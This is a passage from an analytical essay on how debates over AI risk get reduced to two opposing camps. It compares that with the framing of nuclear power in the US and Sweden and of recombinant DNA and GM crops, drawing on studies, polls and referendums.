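Even four categories oversimplify some positions. The founding e/acc post conceded that technology makes it easier to extinguish conscious life, which is hard to reconcile with a risk of zero. "Balanced" here means taking both kinds of risk seriously, so it doesn't describe someone who wants AI to advance quickly in medicine and slowly at the frontier. Gilardi and colleagues worry that dominant narratives could distort research and policy, but this is a hypothesis for now, and they call for research on the narratives' origins and effects.

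Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized, it's worse than that* (2023) described at least three extremes: people trying to ward off doomsday, Andreessen, and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who took a firmly negative view of the industry. The article suggested that the public and policymakers would find a debate with only two sides easier to follow. That is probably right, so editors have a legitimate reason to prefer two sides.

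### A different pair of camps

In 2023 many people divided the debate differently, into "AI ethics" and "AI safety". Some of the angriest criticism of the pause letter came from researchers working on the harms of AI, who thought it drew attention to speculative dangers and away from harms that companies were already causing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) examines the resulting division and argues that it is mostly false.

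In the stereotype, the ethics camp cares about bias and inequality, sees the causes as social, and thinks AI's abilities are overhyped. The safety camp cares about extinction, sees the problem as technical, and believes the hype. Bristow and colleagues were uneasy about repeating even this much, and they advise readers who are short on time to skip ahead to the debunking.

People in the safety camp generally think that developers will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while people in the ethics camp think this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. This disagreement leads to disputes about urgency and funding. But both camps want companies to be more accountable, and they support many of the same policies. Many people also combine views from both camps, and neither stereotype describes other groups, such as open-source developers and security professionals.

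Bristow and colleagues think traditional and social media overstate the conflict. They also argue that dramatic talk of extinction brings media companies readers and revenue, and makes AI companies' products sound powerful. These incentives are plausible, but they explain why extinction gets attention better than why the debate is divided into two sides.

The ethics-safety pair leaves out Andreessen, who rejects both camps' concerns, and the speed pair has no good place for Gebru, who criticizes both accelerationists and the safety camp. Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison of AI narratives includes a text by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. DAIR wants technology to serve marginalized communities and people to be free to refuse harmful systems even when engineers could build them. Its position is about which systems should exist and who decides, and doesn't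 specify a speed.

### Why attacks travel further

A two-sided dispute gives each side an opponent to attack, and attacks do well on social media. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analyzed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*. They counted words for the poster's own political side, words for the other side, and several kinds of emotional language, and estimated how much each additional word changed the number of shares, controlling for factors such as the size of the account's following.

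Each additional word about the other side, such as a politician's name or "left-wing", was associated with about 67 percent higher odds of a post being shared, on average. These increases multiply, so a post with two such words would have about 2.8 times the odds of being shared as a similar post with none.

| Each additional word | News outlets | Members of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| About the other side | +29% to +57% | +58% to +180% |
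| About one's own side | 0% to +37% | −25% to +20% |
| Negative emotion | −2% to +8% | +12% to +45% |
| Moral emotion | +10% to +17% | +5% to +10% |
| Positive emotion | −11% to −2% | −5% to +4% |

Words about the other side predicted sharing better than anything else the researchers measured. Facebook posts with those words also got many more "angry" and "haha" reactions, while posts with words about one's own side got more "love" reactions.

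The study is large but correlational, and a post that mentions the other side isn't always an attack. One of the most shared posts by a liberal news outlet announced that President Trump had been impeached. It counts as a post about the other side, but people surely shared it because it was big news. A related problem, according to *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, is that researchers still needed to work out how references to the other side interact with negativity in general.

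Platforms may add to the effect by deciding what people see. Rathje and colleagues cite a newspaper report that Facebook's researchers warned the company in 2018 that its algorithms exploited people's attraction to divisiveness. But they also cite evidence that American polarization has grown most among older people, who use social media least, so platforms can't be the whole explanation.

These findings may not apply to AI, because the word lists covered Democrats and Republicans and did not include "doomer" or "decel". Party identity is also older and stronger than membership in an AI camp, so the effect is probably weaker in the AI dispute. But even if it were only a fifth as strong, each word about the other camp would raise a post's odds of being shared by about 13 percent, an advantage that a post only about audit requirements would not have.

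### Where the guides put people

News outlets have published guides to the camps in the AI dispute. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (September 15, 2026), a guide by the news agency AFP, describes "warring camps -- and a cautious middle". In an NPR guide from the same month, McQue denies that the debate is a clash between two sides. The table compares AFP's placements with those in the LessWrong post, which started with three sides.

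| Person | AFP guide, 2026 | Three-sided map, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Doomer | Doomer |
| Max Tegmark | Doomer | Doomer |
| Yoshua Bengio | Doomer | Doomer |
| Dario Amodei | Doomer | No place at first, then perhaps with Altman |
| Sam Altman | Cautious middle | No place at first, then tentatively a booster |
| Marc Andreessen | Accelerationist | Booster |
| Yann LeCun | Accelerationist | Booster |
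| Melanie Mitchell | Absent | Realist |
| Timnit Gebru | Absent | Realist |

The guides agree about the people at the extremes but disagree about where to place the heads of the leading AI companies. In 2023 a commenter on the post pointed out that Altman and Amodei fitted none of the three groups, because they warned of existential risk but were also keen to build AI. The writer replied that there were perhaps two kinds of booster, those who thought the risk unlikely and those who, like Altman, thought it real but solvable. The writer also suggested, tentatively, that people at Anthropic might think the same way as Altman. Amodei could therefore be a sort of booster in one guide and a doomer in the other.

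AFP notes that people call Amodei a hypocrite for warning about AI while his company develops it. The charge is strongest if he is a doomer who thinks nobody should build AI. If he thinks companies may build it under certain conditions, the fair question is whether Anthropic meets them, but a reader who knows him only as a "doomer" is unlikely to ask that.

AFP's middle group is also a poor fit for a researcher who wants development to stop only if a model fails a particular test. The group contains OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose caution the guide describes as typical of large corporations that want to avoid being on the wrong side of a political fight. Similarly, AFP lists LeCun among those who want to go faster because he has spent years dismissing existential danger, but that is a view about the size of a risk rather than about speed.

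AFP's account leaves out critics of AI's present harms, apart from mentioning opposition to data centers. A reader who knew the dispute only from AFP would have to guess where Gebru belongs, and might well guess "doomer" because Gebru criticizes the industry.

The evidence is indirect, so it is hard to say how often readers guess like this. Bristow and colleagues cite political science research finding that people stereotype one another more easily when opinions line up in exclusive groups. Reporters learn such groupings too. *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen's map of the camps, began as a talk for incoming AI journalists. His employer trains AI journalists with money from Coefficient Giving, which he discloses is a major player in the story, so some of the people who map the debate are also part of it.

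Two labels have a practical use. A legislator must vote yes or no, and a reporter covering the vote has to explain who is on each side. But those sides may have little to do with the familiar camps. Justen mentions that Steve Bannon, a right-wing populist, and Elizabeth Warren, a progressive senator, were on the same side of an AI bill.

The speakers' own statements make them harder to sort into two camps. Axios' *AI backlash grows as industry splits on how to tell its story* (2026) reported in April that Altman, Amodei and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, each presented AI differently. Altman had compared it both to the "ring of power" and to electricity, so a reporter can make him seem worried or enthusiastic by choosing which comparison to quote.

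### Proposed remedies

Bristow and colleagues suggest ways to weaken the ethics-safety binary, and in a shorter version of their paper they extend the lessons to the tension between accelerationist and cautious views. Institutions could give different concerns to different teams, so that bias and loss of control don't compete for one team's attention. Researchers from different camps could work together on particular policies, as some did in open letters about deepfakes and independent testing. They could also test disputed claims, such as whether talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms. New democratic processes, such as citizens' assemblies on AI, could bring in people who belong to no camp.

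They also suggest that people act as "surprising validators", who say publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own. Rao's accelerationist argument for a slower pace is a good example. A supporter of acceleration who ignored Yudkowsky's argument for slowing down may listen to the same argument from Rao.

Bristow and colleagues don't test their proposals. Some critics reject bridging the divide at all, because they don't think both sides have something of value to offer. The proposals are aimed mostly at researchers and governments, and none changes how editors choose opponents or how platforms rank posts. This is a particular problem for the surprising validator, because someone who writes kindly about the other camp gives up the anger and mockery that often accompanied widely shared posts about opponents in Rathje and colleagues' data.

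## Nuclear power: how a two-sided fight treated conditional positions

By the late 1970s, long before social media, Americans talked about nuclear power as if everyone were either "pro-nuclear" or "antinuclear", although many held views with conditions attached. Some would accept new reactors once the government had somewhere to put the waste. Others supported one type of reactor but opposed another, or had no great fear of accidents but thought the plants cost too much. Several of these positions ended up on a ballot or in a law, so their outcomes are easier to trace than those of qualified opinions about AI.

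### Seven ways of talking about a reactor

The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani published the best-known study of the nuclear power debate, *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power*, in 1989. They traced the debate from 1945 to the years after Chernobyl in television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns, concentrating on periods when events prompted commentary.

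Gamson and Modigliani looked for what they called media packages. Each package has a frame at its center, surrounded by the metaphors, catchphrases, images and historical comparisons that bring the frame to mind, and the reasons people give for it. A cartoonist who draws a reactor as a genie out of its bottle can evoke the rest of the argument without writing it out. Gamson and Modigliani add that a frame "typically implies a range of positions, rather than any single one", so two people can share a package and still disagree about whether to build a plant.

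They found seven packages. The last column of the table gives examples of what a person who accepted each one might want.

| Package | Central idea | Possible position |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Nuclear power is part of technological and economic growth, and its opponents fear change | More plants, perhaps with better safety equipment |
| Energy Independence | The country must stop relying on foreign oil | Nuclear power along with other domestic sources |
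| Soft Paths | People should use less energy and get it from small, renewable sources | No nuclear plants |
| Public Accountability | Companies profit from reactors and nobody makes them answer to the public | Much stricter public control, or closure |
| Not Cost Effective | Nuclear plants are a bad buy | Finish plants that are nearly complete and order no more |
| Runaway | People have released a power they can't control | Closure, or resignation |
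| Devil's Bargain | The benefits are real, but a terrible price will come due | No comfortable choice |

Only Soft Paths rules out nuclear power on principle. A supporter of Public Accountability could support a well-run public reactor, and someone who thought reactors weren't worth the cost could change their mind if the price fell. Devil's Bargain combines the case for nuclear power with the case against it.

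For about twenty years the Progress package had almost no competition. Del Pero (2015), in *'We Are All Harrisburg'*, notes that it appealed to the left as well as the right. In 1962 the radical group Students for a Democratic Society hoped that nuclear energy would help break up "monster cities" into smaller communities. People who feared nuclear weapons could still welcome nuclear power because they saw the atom's peaceful and military uses as opposites. A partial fuel meltdown at the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966 drew little national attention. Gamson and Modigliani attribute this to journalists having no rival package that would have made it a big story.

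By March 1979, when part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, people had several ways of interpreting nuclear power. Supporters had presented it as a route to energy independence after the 1973 oil embargo, and the antinuclear movement had spent years promoting its own interpretations. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* reports that public accountability and runaway technology became the main ways of understanding the accident, and that *Time* put the reactor on its cover under the headline "Nuclear Nightmare".

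Supporters could look at the same accident and say the safety systems had worked. A Los Angeles Times report (1994) noted that nobody died at Three Mile Island and that an independent review found no convincing evidence of more cancer nearby over the next six years. But Retro Report's *Nuclear meltdowns raised fears but growing energy needs may outweigh them* reports that the cleanup took more than a decade and cost almost $1 billion, which makes it hard to call the accident a success.

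Big Think reports that the public accountability, runaway and scientific uncertainty frames grew stronger after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The Progress package survived, with its supporters arguing that the Soviet reactor lacked the kind of containment building American plants had, so the disaster was a lesson about Soviet engineering. Soft Paths, the package many activists favored most, was never prominent in the national media. People who opposed nuclear power because they wanted a different kind of society mostly saw their side represented by people who distrusted the utilities.

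Other researchers might have drawn the packages differently. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, which borrowed some of Gamson and Modigliani's methods, identified four packages in 34 years of antinuclear rhetoric. One is also called Devil's Bargain, but it is an antinuclear package, whereas Gamson and Modigliani's accepts that the benefits of nuclear power are real.

Gamson and Modigliani treat media coverage as the context in which people form opinions, without claiming that it determines them. They think coverage helps explain why support for nuclear power was already falling before Three Mile Island, why it recovered once the burst of publicity ended, and why many people supported nuclear power in general but not a plant in their own community. The Los Angeles Times quotes the sociologist Alan Mazur's simpler explanation for the swings, that opposition to risky technologies "rises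 and falls with the volume of reporting", which would mean that the amount of coverage matters as well as its content.

Gamson and Modigliani observe that, in practice, journalists' rule of balance tends to reduce a controversy to an official position and one alternative, and that it usually applies only if there is organized opposition. A package could therefore get into the news while a particular proposal that fitted it did not. For this reason, the presence of seven packages in the media may be weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that a two-sided fight hides everything else.

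### How an industry lobby became a movement

In the 1950s and 1960s, the nuclear industry needed little public support. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and protecting people from it, which Del Pero calls a significant conflict of interests, and the congressional committee that oversaw the commission was also friendly to the industry. That arrangement ended in the 1970s, as Congress gave the regulatory work to a new agency in 1974 and environmental groups delayed plants through lawsuits and licensing hearings.

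Bert Useem and Mayer Zald studied the nuclear industry's response in *From Pressure Group to Social Movement* (1982). A pressure group tries to persuade officials and needs very few members. As the industry's privileged access to officials weakened and its opponents took their case to the public, the industry had to recruit public supporters of its own. The resulting movement had an industry wing, which could draw on the companies' employees, and a wing of community groups.

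Industry money paid for staff and publicity, but it let opponents dismiss the movement as a corporate front. Community groups that kept their distance from the companies were easier to believe but had less to spend. Effective accelerationism developed in the other order, starting with pseudonymous posters and gaining rich backers later, but it faces a similar suspicion now that investors with AI holdings speak for it.

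The pro-nuclear movement fits the standard conditions for a countermovement better than e/acc does, because its opponents had clearly begun to win and the threatened interests were easy to identify. Not everyone accepts that the opponents came first. *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* (Adair, 2001) examines the fight over the plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, where the Clamshell Alliance began the mass protests, and argues that the political defense of the industry helped to provoke the protest movement. Both accounts may be right about different years, since people had opposed individual plants since the late 1950s without forming a national movement.

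A utility that had already ordered a reactor had good reason to fight about as hard against a condition it might fail to meet as against a ban.

### Proposition 15

Californians voted on such a measure, Proposition 15, on June 8, 1976. Supporters called it the nuclear safeguards initiative. Its text set two main conditions for nuclear power but didn't ban it.

The first condition concerned compensation. A 1957 federal law capped utilities' liability for an accident at $560 million. Unless the federal limits were removed, Proposition 15 would have stopped the construction of new plants and held existing ones to 60 percent of their licensed power. The second condition concerned safety and waste. After five years, existing plants would have had to cut output by 10 percent a year unless the legislature had confirmed, by a two-thirds vote, that safety systems worked and that there was an effective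 way to dispose of the waste.

Opponents called the measure a shutdown of nuclear power and warned about lost jobs and higher electricity bills. Supporters answered that if the industry was as safe as it claimed, it should have no trouble proving it. About two-thirds of voters rejected the measure, and voters in six other states rejected similar measures in November.

The word "shutdown" left out the conditions, much as the labels for today's AI camps do. Still, a voter who understood every clause might reasonably have concluded that the plants would close. Because of the two-thirds requirement, 14 of California's 40 state senators could have forced the plants to reduce their power whatever the engineers found, and nobody in California could repeal a federal liability law. Some people write conditions hoping that nobody will meet them, and it is often impossible to tell this from the text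 alone.

The vote on Proposition 15 therefore can't show whether the two-sided campaign defeated a conditional position or whether voters understood the conditions and disliked them. A poll asking people what they thought the measure would do and how they meant to vote could have distinguished between the two explanations.

### The condition that passed

Days before the vote, Governor Jerry Brown signed a package of milder nuclear bills. One barred new plants until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste". It didn't apply to existing plants or require a two-thirds vote.

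Legislators had offered the bills as an alternative to Proposition 15, and opponents of the initiative could now say that California didn't need it. This looks like a helpful radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme demand increases support for a moderate one. The bills might have passed anyway, but the approaching vote very likely affected their timing.

Utilities challenged the waste law in court, arguing that only the federal government could regulate reactor safety. In April 1983 the US Supreme Court agreed that radiation safety was a federal matter but upheld the law because it accepted California's explanation that the law's purpose was economic. California had argued that a plant might have to stop running if nobody could remove its waste, leaving customers to pay for an idle plant. The justices declined to look for the legislators' true motive.

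An antinuclear activist and an accountant could support the condition for different reasons. It survived in court because the state could present it in the accountant's terms, as a way to protect customers' money.

The condition has worked as a ban on new plants, which is discouraging for anyone who thinks of conditions as a middle way. Nobody has met it in fifty years because the United States still has no permanent repository for this waste. Its supporters didn't need to win another vote. Companies that wanted to build in California couldn't meet the condition themselves, because the law made them wait for the federal government.

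In 1977 Sweden passed a law with a similar aim that required reactor owners themselves to show how they would dispose of a new reactor's waste with complete safety before they could load fuel into it. Critics thought this too was a ban in disguise. The companies set up a joint project, produced a plan within the year, and got new reactors running after a political fight over whether the plan was good enough. The same line of research led to a method of burying the waste in copper canisters in bedrock, and construction of a repository began at Forsmark in January 2025.

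The comparison suggests asking who has the power to meet any given condition, and whether they want to. But comparing two places can't prove much, and Swedish and American geology and politics differ in many ways.

Wisconsin had a law like California's until its legislature repealed it in 2016. *No conflict, no coverage* (2018) found that the news media missed the repeal. Interviews with people in politics and the industry's public relations revealed a concerted effort to frame the change, and journalists, who are trained to look for conflict, did not cover any opposition. This complicates the complaint about two-sided news. A fight over Wisconsin's waste condition might have oversimplified it, but without one, most people never heard that it was being repealed.

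### Sweden's three options

Sweden's referendum on nuclear power, held on March 23, 1980, gave voters a third option. Olof Palme, the leader of the Social Democrats, had opposed holding a referendum but changed his position after Three Mile Island. When Swedes voted, six reactors were running and six more were finished or under construction.

| Option | Main supporters | Terms | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
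| Line 1 | Moderates (conservatives) | Use at most twelve reactors, then phase them out as the need for electricity allows | 18.9% |
| Line 2 | Social Democrats and Liberals | The same, plus energy saving and public ownership of major power plants | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | Centre Party and Left Party Communists | No more reactors, and close the six running ones within ten years | 38.7% |

Another 3.3 percent of voters left their ballots blank. Nobody could vote to keep nuclear power indefinitely or to build a thirteenth reactor.

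Lines 1 and 2 used almost the same words about reactors. The Social Democrats didn't want to campaign on the same side as the conservatives, and the conservatives couldn't support public ownership, which appeared on the back of the Line 2 ballot. There was therefore a third option partly because of party rivalry. Line 2's slogan was to phase out nuclear power "with reason", an attempt to take a position between the other two.

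Many people nonetheless treated the vote as a yes-or-no question, with Lines 1 and 2 as yes and Line 3 as no. Counted that way, 58 percent of voters supported nuclear power. But all three options promised to phase it out eventually, so one could also say that nearly 97 percent voted against it.

Parliament decided that the last reactor should close by 2010, a date that appeared on none of the ballots. That decision turned Line 2's condition, that the country could do without the electricity, into a deadline. In practice, closures still depended on the condition, because governments kept finding that they needed the power. The first reactor closed in 1999. In 2010, parliament voted narrowly to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. Six of the twelve reactors are still running, and in 2025 parliament approved state support for building more.

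Offering three choices let more people vote for something close to what they believed, and the option with the most votes was a gradual, conditional one. But the vote did little to settle what the condition meant. If the ballot had specified how much replacement electricity would be enough and who would judge, later governments would have had less room to argue.

### Choosing between reactors

President Jimmy Carter, who had trained in nuclear engineering as a naval officer, treated types of reactor differently. The industry had put much of its hope in breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use. Del Pero explains that the fuel they make is plutonium, which can also be used in bombs, while ordinary U.S. reactors run on uranium that isn't enriched enough for a weapon. In 1977 Carter moved to halt work on a commercial breeder at Clinch River, Tennessee, and to postpone reprocessing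 spent fuel, but he continued to accept ordinary reactors.

This distinction between technologies was based on a particular danger, and a label such as "pro-nuclear" could not express it. Congress kept funding Clinch River against Carter's wishes. It ended the project in 1983, after Carter had left office, largely because costs had risen so much. Carter got the outcome he wanted, but probably not because of his argument about weapons.

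Even careful researchers tended to put conditional opinions on a single scale. Regulation's *Nuclear power decision makers speak* (1983) surveyed 274 decision makers and offered four answers to the question of how the country should proceed, ranging from rapid development to dismantling the existing plants. It separated activists from the other groups under the heading "Activists vs. Everybody Else". Four answers were better than two, but they still measured speed. Someone who wanted ordinary reactors without breeders, or new plants only after the government had dealt with the waste, would have had to pick the closest answer.

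### What Americans think now

Much of the American public's fear of nuclear plants has faded. *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, by Bisconti Research, a pollster that has long worked for the nuclear industry, reports that 35 percent of Americans rated the plants' safety high in 1984 and 46 percent rated it low. In 2021, 57 percent rated it high and 19 percent low. Gallup, which has less of a stake, found that support for nuclear energy fell from 62 percent in 2010 to 44 percent in 2016, then recovered to 61 percent in 2025.

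Support for building more nuclear plants has grown in both parties, but the gap between them has barely changed. According to the Pew Research Center, support rose from 53 to 69 percent among Republicans between 2020 and 2025, and from 37 to 52 percent among Democrats, so the gap went from 16 points to 17. Someone who looked only at the gap would miss that by 2025 a slight majority of Democrats supported more plants, as most Republicans did.

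Politicians agree about nuclear power more than voters do. In 2024 the Senate voted 88 to 2 for a law to speed up the licensing of new reactors, and President Trump has since called for quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. Climate change gave many Democrats a reason to reconsider nuclear power, and rising demand for electricity gave both parties a reason to do so. Ainsworth (2026) studied how a technology associated with catastrophe came to seem necessary for cutting carbon emissions, and which older ways of talking about risk make both views possible.

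Gamson and Modigliani noticed a gap between support for nuclear power in general and support for a plant nearby, and that gap may now matter more than the one between the parties. The National Academies' *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (2023) still ranks public opposition among the most prominent obstacles to building new plants.

Better publicity alone probably won't close that gap. *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), a guide to communicating about nuclear energy, recommends that the industry also be more open with the communities around existing and proposed plants and consult them more. It adds that companies developing advanced reactors will have to finish their projects on time and on budget.

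Majority opinion on nuclear power has shifted, but the old insults are still in use. The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* describes advocates who attribute opposition to irrational fear, and reports that the activist Michael Shellenberger has called skeptics "enemies of the earth". Someone who objects only to the price of a new reactor has little reason to think that description fits them.

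### What carries over to AI

Three Mile Island is relevant to people on both sides of the AI dispute who expect an accident to settle it. Some of the fuel had melted at Fermi too, but by 1979 a large movement had given people reasons to draw broader conclusions from such an accident. The AI camps already have their interpretations. If an AI system caused serious but not catastrophic damage, those who want a slowdown would probably call it a warning, and accelerationists could say that people had contained it.

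AI has had no accident as widely known as Chernobyl. Warnings about extinction concern something that has never happened, so skeptics can dismiss them more easily than they could dismiss antinuclear warnings after 1986. The lack of such an accident also makes conditions harder to write. Engineers know roughly how reactors fail, so a regulator can specify the temperature at which a reactor must shut down, but researchers still disagree about which test would show that a powerful AI system is safe.

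A nuclear plant is also a large object in a known place. Del Pero reports that in 1970 the citizens of Eugene, Oregon, voted to delay a proposed plant for four years. No town can do that to an AI model. People can oppose a data center, and many do, but neighbors who object to its noise or water use may have no opinion about superintelligence, and the company can train the same model somewhere else.

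Nuclear power came out of a weapons program, so governments controlled the materials from the beginning and the public associated reactors with bombs. Commercial AI came mostly from companies and universities, and many people first encountered it as a helpful chatbot. The argument from national rivalry is similar, though. Supporters of nuclear power warned about dependence on foreign oil, and supporters of faster AI warn about China. Both warnings make any condition seem to help a foreign power.

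The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI is probably time. A reactor takes years to build, and interest on its owner's debt builds up meanwhile. A utility that had borrowed $1 billion at 10 percent would owe about $1.6 billion after five more years without selling any electricity. Opponents could therefore stop a plant by delaying it, and the industry had reason to treat a call to wait as a call to stop. A long pause would hurt AI companies too, because they also borrow and their chips lose value quickly, but a new model can follow the last one within months. California's energy commission could wait for a waste technology while nobody built anything. An AI regulator who took two years to decide whether a model had met a condition would be ruling on a model that its maker had already replaced.

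## Genetically modified crops: why case-by-case views lost ground in some places

In 1974 biologists who had just learned to join DNA from different species stopped some of their own experiments. Within a year they agreed on conditions for restarting most of them. In 1999 several European governments said they would block new genetically modified (GM) crops until the European Union had rules for labeling and tracing them. The EU adopted the rules, but Europe's farmers still grow hardly any GM crops.

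### A pause that biologists could end

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. When the technique appeared in 1973, some researchers worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or insert DNA from animal viruses into them. The group also urged caution about adding animal DNA to bacteria, but it did not ask for limits on other research in molecular biology.

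In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide how recombinant DNA research should proceed. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended stricter precautions as the estimated danger rose. Much of the work needed little more than good laboratory habits. Riskier work needed special rooms and weakened bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory, and scientists were to postpone a few of the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, turned these recommendations into rules for the scientists it funded. It began to relax the rules a few years later, when the feared accidents did not happen.

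This pause was easier to keep than most because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them relied on public money that NIH could withdraw, and hardly any companies had products at stake. Researchers also knew what they had to do to resume work. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss, for instance, bred a strain of bacteria too weak to survive in the human gut. California's reactor builders had no such way to meet their condition.

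Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the participants as "an elite group of scientists, policymakers, and journalists". Few of them studied ecology, and nobody spoke for laboratory workers or the people who lived nearby. The organizers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. That probably helped the meeting reach agreement in four days, but it left other people with questions. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of local residents to study them. The residents had not taken part in Asilomar, but they reached much the same kind of conditional position. They recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed early in 1977.

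Asilomar dealt with organisms that were supposed to stay indoors. A crop is useful only if farmers plant it outside, so weakened bacteria and special rooms were no help in deciding which crops to allow.

### Why supermarkets mattered so much

In *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), the sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro argue that a small international network of activists changed how the public saw GM crops and closed markets to them. A shared worldview kept the activists committed through years of little success, and the industry's organization and culture gave them openings. Companies such as Monsanto, for example, thought of farmers as their customers and paid much less attention to the people who would eat the food.

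The first GM soybeans reached Europe from America in late 1996, mixed with ordinary beans, so shoppers could not choose between them. Earlier that year the British government had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, after years of assurances that beef was safe. Activists pressured the supermarkets. A few chains sold most of Britain's groceries, often under their own names, and competed for shoppers' trust. When the frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, its rivals had to do the same or explain why they hadn't.

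American activists had a harder time. The Nation's *Food Fight Comes to America* describes some who had struggled for decades to get the attention of the press, the public and regulators. The Food and Drug Administration had officially opposed labels and mandatory safety tests for GM food since 1992, so shoppers ate GM ingredients without knowing it and couldn't tell which products to refuse. American farmers adopted the new seeds quickly, and GM varieties now account for more than 90 percent of the country's corn, soybeans and cotton.

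Case-by-case judgment suffered in both places, though in different ways. Americans who would eat some GM foods but not others couldn't tell them apart. In Britain, Sainsbury's and Safeway had sold a clearly labeled GM tomato purée since 1996. It cost less than ordinary purée and sold well. The supermarkets dropped it in 1999 along with their other GM products, because a chain that promised food without GM ingredients couldn't easily make an exception for one popular product.

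Wood, a former manager of crop gene banks, attacks this kind of sociology in *David Wood Reviews Fighting for the Future of Food*, complaining that sociologists simply assume GM crops harm poor farmers. That is a fair complaint about motives, but it doesn't affect the explanation of how activists won. A bigger weakness of that explanation is that Europe and America differed in so many ways in the 1990s that no comparison can show how much the supermarkets mattered. The same campaign might have failed without mad cow disease, for example.

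### The moratorium of 1998 to 2004

The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labeling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. No law imposed the halt, so people call it a de facto moratorium. The rules took effect in April 2004, and a month later the European Commission approved a GM sweet corn for sale as food.

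The governments had gotten what they asked for, but little changed in shops or fields. Supermarkets did not want to stock food with a label that many shoppers took as a warning. Several governments kept opposing individual crops, and since 2015 EU law has let them ban cultivation at home without disputing a crop's safety. Farmers in the EU grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

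Some of the governments may have wanted only new rules, while others were probably glad of any reason to wait. Their motives made little difference to the crops' developers. During those six years, seed companies turned to other markets and shops built a reputation for avoiding GM ingredients, and new rules alone could not undo either change.

### Regulating the method or the plant

Regulators can decide which plants need special approval based on how the plants were made or on their traits. The United States chose the second approach in 1986, when it told existing agencies to judge biotechnology products by their properties. Canada went further and reviews plants with new traits however they were made. A 1990 EU law instead required special approval for genetically modified organisms.

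Suppose two varieties of oilseed rape both survive the same weedkiller. Breeders found one among plants with random mutations, and engineers made the other by inserting a gene. Farmers would use both in the same way, and in both cases weeds might become resistant to the chemical. A regulator who judges the plants themselves would have the same questions about both, but one who judges how they were made may have to examine the engineered variety for years and approve the other with little review.

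A method-based law still allows case-by-case judgment, and the EU has always required a separate risk assessment for each GM crop. But all GM crops share a legal category, a label and an expensive approval process, whatever their purpose. Large companies can afford that process more easily than a university that has developed a disease-resistant potato, so the crops that reach the public tend to be the ones that critics of big companies like least. The public then judges the whole category by those crops.

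There are reasonable arguments for looking at the method used to make a crop. A new technique can produce plants that no breeder could have made, and regulators may not yet know which properties to check. People may also care how their food is made, as they do with free-range eggs, even if it tastes the same. The American system also isn't as purely product-based as its defenders suggest. The Department of Agriculture's powers came from a law on plant pests, so it reviewed plants engineered with DNA from a pest. In 2011 it decided it had no authority over a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass because the grass's makers had used no such DNA.

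Gene editing made the European approach harder to defend. Breeders have long used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and EU law exempts the resulting plants from its GM rules because these methods have a long safety record. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover newer methods such as gene editing. A plant with one deliberate change therefore needed approval as a GM organism, even though a plant with hundreds of random changes could go straight to ordinary variety testing.

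### What people think when someone asks them

European opinion on GM food was more varied than the selection in supermarkets. The EU's Eurobarometer surveys cover about 1,000 people per country in most member states. George Gaskell and colleagues used them in *GM Foods and the Misperception of Risk Perception* (2004) to distinguish people who saw only benefits in GM food from those who saw only risks and those who saw both and might be weighing the two. For many respondents, whether they saw a benefit mattered much more than whether they saw a risk.

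Gaskell and colleagues concluded that Europeans rejected GM food mainly because they saw no benefit to themselves. This fits the success of the cheap tomato purée, since most other GM crops of the time helped farmers rather than shoppers. But people who already dislike GM food may deny that it has benefits because they dislike it, and a survey taken at one time can't show which opinion came first.

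In the 2010 Eurobarometer, 61 percent of people in the EU disagreed that the development of GM food should be encouraged. Respondents also gave their views on apples with an added gene for disease resistance, which would need less pesticide. Support was 33 percent when the gene came from another species, such as a bacterium, and 55 percent when it came from a wild apple. Since both apples were described as needing less pesticide, people were probably responding to where the gene came from. EU law at the time treated both apples as GM organisms, although most respondents supported the one with the wild apple gene.

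Public forums may attract people who have already made up their minds. In 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate called GM Nation?, and about 37,000 people returned its questionnaire. Of these, 54 percent did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances, while 18 percent would accept them if there were no risk of contaminating other crops. A separate survey with a more representative sample found many more undecided people. Officials who read only the questionnaires would have underestimated how many people could still change their minds.

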